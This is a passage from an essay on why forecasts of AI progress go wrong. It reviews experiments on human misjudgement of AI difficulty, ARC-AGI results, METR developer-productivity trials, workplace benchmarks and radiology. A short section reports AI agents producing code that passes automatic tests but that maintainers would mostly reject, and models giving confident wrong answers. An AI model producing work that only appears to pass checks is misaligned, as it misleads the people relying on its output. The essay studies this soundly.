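Two rival accounts give evolution a smaller role or none. The first is that AI masters a task early when there is plenty of data to learn from. Erdil combines this with the evolutionary explanation, and expects AI to do well where it can train on far more examples than a person could see in a lifetime. The second, which Narayanan offers tentatively, is that AI masters a task early when a program can check the results. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which it won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out which were good.

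The availability of training data and the ease of checking results both explain progress in image recognition, since people had labelled large numbers of photographs and a label is easy to check. They also explain walking better than evolution does. Animals walked long before any handled cloth, so on Moravec's reasoning walking should be the harder skill to build. But a legged robot can practise in simulation, where a fall does no damage and a program detects it at once. Cloth is hard to simulate, and judging a folded shirt takes another vision system. Robots walked over rough ground well before any could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Legs and hands are also different engineering problems, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

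The two rival explanations, checkability and the supply of data, are harder to tell apart, because a model can generate its own training data for a task that can be checked automatically. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games against itself. Short factual questions such as those in SimpleQA do separate the two. Their answers are very easy to check, yet o4-mini got most of them wrong. Practice can't teach a model a fact it has never seen, so a shortage of data explains the failure and checkability doesn't. Training on extra technical text also contributed much to Minerva's improvement on MATH in 2022.

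Whether AI should master novels or research mathematics first depends on whether training data or ease of checking matters more. In 2024, Erdil thought that novels had abundant training data and that a lack of good data was the only obstacle in mathematical and scientific research. If only data mattered, novels should come first. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to write a bestselling novel before it could prove routine, publishable theorems. If checking matters more, mathematics should come first, because software can verify a formal proof but not the quality of a novel.

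AI agents have since settled the open questions in mathematics that Cotra described, while there has been no equally clear success in fiction. This favours checkability as an explanation, with some reservations. Erdil had expected synthetic data to get around the shortage of data in mathematics, and automatic checking is one way to produce it. A bestseller also depends on publicity and on readers' willingness to buy a book written by AI, so a system could write well enough for years before one of its books became a bestseller.

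## Experiments on how people judge what machines find hard

Moravec's paradox explains forecasting errors only if people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for themselves. Since 2023 several teams have tested this directly, mostly by showing people some of a model's answers and asking them to predict others. The experiments used existing models, so the researchers knew what each model got right and could measure the misjudgements exactly. But because people were not predicting what future models would do, the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

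### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) and to adults recruited online. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who failed it, so human success falls by ten points for each ten-point rise in difficulty. ChatGPT's success fell by about one point, which chance could explain. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone solved and roughly a fifth of those that most people failed.

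Other participants then earned money for predicting performance. Of these, 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved a given problem, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. With each ten-point rise in human difficulty, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore treated human difficulty as about half as informative for ChatGPT as for a person, but it barely predicted ChatGPT's performance.

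Next, participants saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on another problem, and revised their prediction. Dreyfuss and Raux expected them to infer a single level of ability from each result, as examiners do. In an invented example, a strong solver gets 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, a weak solver gets 80% and 10%, and an observer starts out thinking a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak.

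| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 5% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% |

Participants lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. However, its failures on easy problems were no stronger evidence of low ability than its failures on hard ones. Patel described a similar inference when he imagined seeing a late-2025 model in 2020.

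Some people kept relying too much on an AI even after repeated feedback. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a typing animation, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, and Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make overuse as tempting as possible.

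They also tested people's reactions to a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current or expecting parents saw wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were errors a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. After the stranger errors, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3% respectively, or about six and fifteen people, went on to use it, so the effect on use is less certain than the effect on trust.

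Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies that people adopt a new AI system too late and then use it for too much. At first its odd failures put them off. Once it does well on something hard, they assume it will also do well on everything easier. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

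### Trusting a better model in the wrong places

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, studied the same kind of inference over a much wider range of subjects. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. An online participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples.

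For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not change their estimates for arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that people react more to mistakes.

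Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people would use well if they relied on these estimates. A more capable model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might rightly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but see the stronger one do multivariable calculus and trust it with all mathematics. The stronger model would then answer more of the user's questions wrongly, even though it does at least as well as the weaker one on every question.

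To measure this, they scored how well people's estimates matched each model's answers. If *b* is the estimated chance of a right answer, a question the model gets right adds *b* to the score, and one it gets wrong adds α(1 − *b*). They divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger α penalises misplaced trust more heavily. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Kalai and colleagues later used the same arithmetic to penalise models for guessing.

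| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so the score is close to the average probability people gave that the model would fail them. GPT-4 scored 0.379, which means people gave it, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it failed. People probably trust GPT-4 more, even on questions it fails, because it answers more questions correctly and they see more correct answers from it.

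The reversal is small, however. In estimates from 500 pairs of questions per model, GPT-4 trails Alpaca by 1.3 points at the 99% threshold, but it is ahead at 90% and leads by 10.3 points at 50%. The comparison also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, and nobody actually deployed a model. The finding that people extend their trust in a model to the wrong questions is better supported than the ranking of models at high stakes.

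### No safe range of easy questions

These misjudgements would matter less if models were reliable on questions that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper in Nature. They gave successive models from several families tasks that included addition, rearranging scrambled letters, geography and science questions, and measured how hard people found each item. The models generally did better on items that people found easier, but the larger, more heavily trained models still made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Those models also declined to answer less often than their predecessors, so more of their failures were confident wrong answers.

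People did not catch enough of the errors to make up for this. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, said in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on the models and cannot recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. He concluded that asking users to supervise the models was not the solution.

Zhou and colleagues found a positive relationship between human and machine difficulty, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux found none. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems were all multiple-choice questions of a kind that ChatGPT usually solved. Zhou's items ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, and adding very long numbers is harder than adding short ones for nearly any person or machine. Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide to machine difficulty across a wide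 range of difficulty, but a poor one within a narrow range.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole Nature study on models from 2025 or 2026. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples in which newer systems of 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same faults, but they called the examples anecdotal. At least some models have since become more likely to admit ignorance. GPT-5-thinking-mini, for instance, declined to answer about half of the questions on SimpleQA. Factual errors remain common on hard recall tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one such test scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. That test does not single out easy questions, so it is still unknown whether there is a range of easy questions that today's best models answer reliably.

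### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of AI ability, where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's staff at their level, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

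Some consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all part of developing a new product and bringing it to market. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated 40% higher.

Other consultants analysed a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Finding the right answer required checking figures in a spreadsheet against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The average difference was about 19 percentage points.

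The experiment shows that a task beyond the model's ability can look like ordinary consulting work, and that trained professionals did not reliably notice when they were given one. It can't show how common such tasks are in consulting, because the researchers built this one on purpose. Averaging the gain on one job and the loss on the other also wouldn't give GPT-4's overall effect.

*What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, marked the study's formal publication in March 2026, but the consultants' results still come from GPT-4. There seems to be no published rerun with a current model. Models have improved since 2023 at work like comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes, so the loss might well disappear in a rerun.

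A rough calculation suggests how a better model would change the result. Assume that GPT-4 always gave the wrong answer, and that consultants who ignored it did as well as those without AI. The results then imply that between 16% and 29% of consultants followed it. If a newer model always gave the right answer and consultants followed it just as often, 87% to 89% would be correct. Compared with working without AI, that is a gain of three to five points, whereas GPT-4 caused a loss of 14 to 25. The gain is smaller than the loss because most consultants could already solve the case, which a forecast based only on the AI's accuracy would miss.

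### Tests that people find easy

Researchers have also built tests from tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without training. In June 2022, when Minerva solved half of the competition problems in MATH, language models could solve almost none of these puzzles.

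Chollet's group, ARC Prize, has released two harder versions. ARC Prize (2025) described the design of ARC-AGI-2 as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games with no instructions, in which the player sees a grid and a list of allowed moves and has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Version | Released | Scores at or near release | Later scores |
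|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Almost 0% for language models of 2020 | 87.5% (o3, December 2024); 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% for plain language models, single digits for models that reason first | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The o3 score comes from Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, the newer ARC-AGI-1 score from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the ARC-AGI-2 score from Google's announcement of the model. Entrants in ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-2 competition, who had limited computing power, did far less well, with a top score of 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The ARC-AGI-3 figure at release is from ARC Prize (2026). Other sources give slightly higher figures, all below 1%.

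#### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and it scored 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

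Many reports compared 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in July. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that it had published the same comparison. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large rise in about two months.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already done much better with a different set-up. OpenAI said in July that Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet there was one ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol finished all six levels of that game once it could retain its reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness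 Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had models write each game's rules as a program and test them. They report that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%. They reran the games with low scores and kept the better attempt, and ARC Prize has not verified their result. Still, much of the poor performance in July seems to have come from a lack of memory rather than ability.

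The human score is 100%, but an average person might score lower. People as a group can solve every game. However, a level's human baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, so those who gave up do not count.

#### How long the gap lasted

Every version of ARC-AGI began with a large gap between people and machines because its designers kept the kinds of puzzle that existing systems failed at the time. The initial gap is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last. Systems took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. A model reached 77% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year, and Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months with the less favourable harness.

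Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's researchers expected that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even on games the systems could solve. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The researchers had spent years studying tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. They underpredicted progress because they expected a known weakness to persist, not because they assumed that AI would find the same tasks hard as people do.

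### From judging today's models to forecasting

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI will master ten tasks at a rate of one a year, in an order unrelated to how hard people find them. A forecaster correctly expects one a year, but assumes the order will run from easiest to hardest for people. Her average error is exactly zero, because her list and the real one contain the same ten dates, so her early and late errors cancel. Ignoring direction, her dates are off by an average of 3.3 years.

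Some of these errors have a predictable direction. She expects the task that people find hardest to arrive in year ten and the easiest in year one, but on average each arrives halfway through the decade. She therefore tends to underpredict the hardest task and overpredict the easiest. Her errors on tasks in the middle of the list go either way.

This weakens Narayanan's objection to using Moravec's paradox in forecasting. He argued that how hard a task is for humans may be unrelated to how hard it is for machines. Even if so, forecasters who confuse the two will expect too little of AI at mathematics and too much at laundry. They will tend to make the same errors, to a lesser degree, if the two kinds of difficulty partly agree, as Zhou and colleagues found. So the errors that people cite as evidence for the paradox would occur even if it were false.

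The surveys of AI researchers loosely fit the idea that people judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for humans, since the 2016 respondents were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. But other explanations also fit that result, and the researchers certainly knew more about machines than they would need to rank tasks by human difficulty.

The experiments also gave people a different task from forecasting. In the two belief experiments, members of the public predicted how a fixed model would handle a given question. Forecasters have to predict what a model that doesn't exist yet will do, which means guessing how much companies will spend and which methods will work. Coulom was wrong about Go because he didn't foresee DeepMind's effort, and no test of how people judge existing programs would have revealed that error.

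Expertise might reduce projection, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much. The consultants were skilled at their own work and still reached the wrong answer by following GPT-4, and METR found that experienced programmers misjudged how much AI tools had helped them. Forecasters also get less feedback than these participants did, since someone who forecasts a milestone ten years ahead may learn the result only once. After 60 rounds with immediate results, more than a quarter of the people in Dreyfuss and Raux's better-performing group still chose the wrong policy.

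A more direct and fairly cheap test would be to ask people to rate how hard each of the 32 milestones in the AI researchers' survey is for a person, then check whether the ratings predict which milestones arrived early or late. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would need dates for the milestones that graders have not ruled on since 2023, and a rule for tasks such as sorting very long lists, which people find easy to understand but exhausting to do.

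## Test scores against measured usefulness at work

Forecasters' errors may depend less on the task than on whether the result is measured by a test score or by its effect on real work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument for expecting test scores and real effects to diverge.

### From a method to its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt the product early, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt, sometimes by reorganising how they work. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies the idea to law firms. A new language model is an invention,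 a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool spreads only when firms adopt it.

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and a model can pass the bar exam before anyone has built a tool that lawyers want to use. Adoption then depends on worker training, regulation and the redesign of jobs, and better models speed up only part of that work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. If they are right, people who predict economic effects directly from test scores will expect them too early.

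AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, which counts against the claim that adoption must be slow. But revenue shows only that people are buying and using AI. To find out whether customers get more done, someone has to measure how much work people finish with AI and without it.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, measured how AI affected the time programmers took to do their work. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, such as fixing a program that wrongly split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences. They forecast how long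 each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

Thirty-four economists and 54 machine-learning experts also forecast the effect. They had a detailed description of the experiment and earned money for accurate forecasts. The table converts the forecasts and the result into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

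| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the forecasts. The economists had no AI product to sell, and their forecasts were as wrong as those of the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. Sales motives therefore can't explain this overprediction.

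The tasks the programmers expected to take long generally did, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual time when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. They misjudged only the effect of AI, even after months of experience.

The programmers could also ignore the AI whenever they liked, so the slowdown means that they chose to use it on tasks that took longer with it. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

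Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers' optimism about AI, their deep familiarity with the code, the size and age of the projects, the AI's low reliability, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. A beginner, or someone starting a new project, might well have worked faster with the same tools. Earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 56% and 21% on artificial exercises, one of which was to write a very basic web server. The experts extrapolated reasonably from that evidence, but they overestimated how well it would apply to large, old projects.

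### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

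METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

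The first trial also had this problem to some extent. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. The first trial may therefore have overstated the slowdown by an unknown amount.

The programmers' forecast was wrong by more than 40 percentage points, but it may have been less than a year too early, because the 18% saving in the late 2025 follow-up is not far from the 24% they had expected earlier that year. The economists and machine-learning experts had expected larger savings, and the new data don't show whether programmers reached them later.

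In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the survey asked about value (METR 2026). The estimates for value are lower because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive display of her data in an hour, but the project may hardly need one. Respondents expected the value multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027, a forecast METR will be able to check only against later self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

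METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants could not choose their tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show whether AI helps, but it suggests that the benefit grew quickly in 2026, at least on a task where success is measured by a program's speed.

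### AI research at Anthropic

AI appears to have sped up AI development at Anthropic more than one sceptical forecaster expected. METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI raised the pace by roughly 70%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

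The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario overpredicted the research speed-up in 2025. It forecast that the speed-up would reach 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and METR estimates that Anthropic has come close. But the scenario's figure covers only progress in AI software, whereas METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose, whatever the cause.

METR's estimate is based on benchmark scores, which makes it awkward evidence about a gap between scores and usefulness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. In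 informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally.

### Code that passes the tests

One reason for the slowdown in 2025 is that code can pass an automatic test and still be unfit to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks by itself from two of the projects in the trial. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers guessed that each would take a person 26 minutes to repair, about a third of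 the time the original programmers had spent on the whole task.

In 2026 METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes open-source projects accept, review 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its solutions.

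Even on this generous scale, maintainers' approval was on average 24 points below the automatic score, and METR (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests. Approval also seemed to rise more slowly than the automatic score, but this depends on which models are included. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

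OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject a solution that is just as good as the original, because programmers write them to check one particular change. When METR had maintainers review some failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem on which the tests had rejected valid work.

Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were only modestly too high for 2025. But judging by these studies, anyone who read the score as the share of real software problems AI could solve on its own would have been wrong by much more, even with a perfect forecast.

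### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers have tried to close the gap by building tests from work that people are paid for. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By OpenAI's own figures, its GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025 and its GPT-5.4 83% in March 2026.

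The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and the best score was still below 4% at the start of 2026.

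GDPval scores rose quickly, as benchmark scores usually do, from under half to more than four-fifths in about six months. The tasks come from real occupations but leave out much of what makes those occupations hard. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the model never has to work out what a client wants or learn how an office does things.

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are harder to interpret. Its projects are longer, and many involve video or three-dimensional design, which language models handle less well than text. Grading is also all or nothing, so a system can improve while its score barely moves. Scores on MATH also began very low and then rose quickly. Nobody could have forecast the first score on either workplace test, because neither test existed. Someone who relied on just one of them in early 2026 would have concluded either that AI could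 already do most professional work or that it could do almost none.

### What firms and projects report

Data on whole projects and firms come closer to the last stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on their work. Both figures can be true if, for example, writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total work per release then falls to 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The rest of the work, such as choosing features and checking for faults, then limits output.

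Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar limit in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The projects produced much more code for about two months, then returned to roughly their old pace. Warnings from automatic code checkers stayed about 30% higher, and the code remained more complex. Both studies show a gap between activity and output that could mislead forecasters, but neither had a forecast to compare with, so they don't show that anyone overpredicted.

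In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Executives often can't separate AI's effect from other influences on profit, so the flat figure may hide small gains. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI agents quickly make large firms much more profitable. No forecast of either figure seems to exist.

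The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, and their answers implied 6.6% by early that autumn, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues (2024). The actual figure was roughly 6%, so firms slightly overpredicted their use. The bureau later widened its question to cover AI in any business function, which raised the reported share. Under the new wording, reported use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Firms' short-term forecasts were close, while the LEAP panel's forecast of AI use at work was too low. Forecasters seem to have misjudged how much AI would help the people who use it more than how many would use it.

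### Radiology

A famous forecast about radiology is now ten years old, which allows a longer test. In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

His forecast had two parts, one about what machines could do and one about how many radiologists hospitals would need. The first soon looked correct. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than four radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology.

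The second part of Hinton's prediction was wrong. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48% since 2015. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

Some of the reasons are technical. Most tools look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist may also find things on a scan that nobody was looking for. Mousa reports that a program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply its training data. A test that uses images from the same hospitals as the training data would not reveal this drop.

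Legal limits on using AI to read scans without a doctor would remain even if the programs were excellent. American regulators have cleared most of these programs as aids to a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report. A program that works alone must meet a stricter standard, and some insurers refuse to cover mistakes made by AI. But in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a doctor.

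Radiologists would have stayed employed for economic reasons even without those obstacles. One study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. Cheaper reading also increases demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read some kinds of scan almost twice as fast, but doctors ordered so many more that the radiologists' workload did not shrink.

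A large Swedish trial of breast screening helps separate these reasons. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram, and the AI mostly replaced the second reading. The AI worked in ordinary clinics and the law allowed its use, so it reduced radiologists' work, but at least one of them still read every scan.

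Hinton's forecast held up on narrow tests but failed on employment. The difference between mental and physical tasks doesn't explain this, since reading an X-ray involves no handling of objects. The difference between a test and a job explains it better. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His ten-year forecast period ends in late 2026.

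## Reliability, rare cases and the record of deployed systems

American doctors still sign off on nearly every scan that a program reads, partly because a program that is accurate on average can still miss something serious. For most unsupervised work, a system's success rate must reach some threshold before people will rely on it alone. Forecasters who extrapolate from average scores can misjudge how far away that threshold is, because small error rates add up over long tasks and many failures come from very rare situations.

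### How small errors add up

If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 80% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.78% of the time.

| Success on the whole task | Success needed per step | Average steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 99% | 100 |
| 50% | 99.31% | 145 |
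| 80% | 99.78% | 450 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 9,950 |

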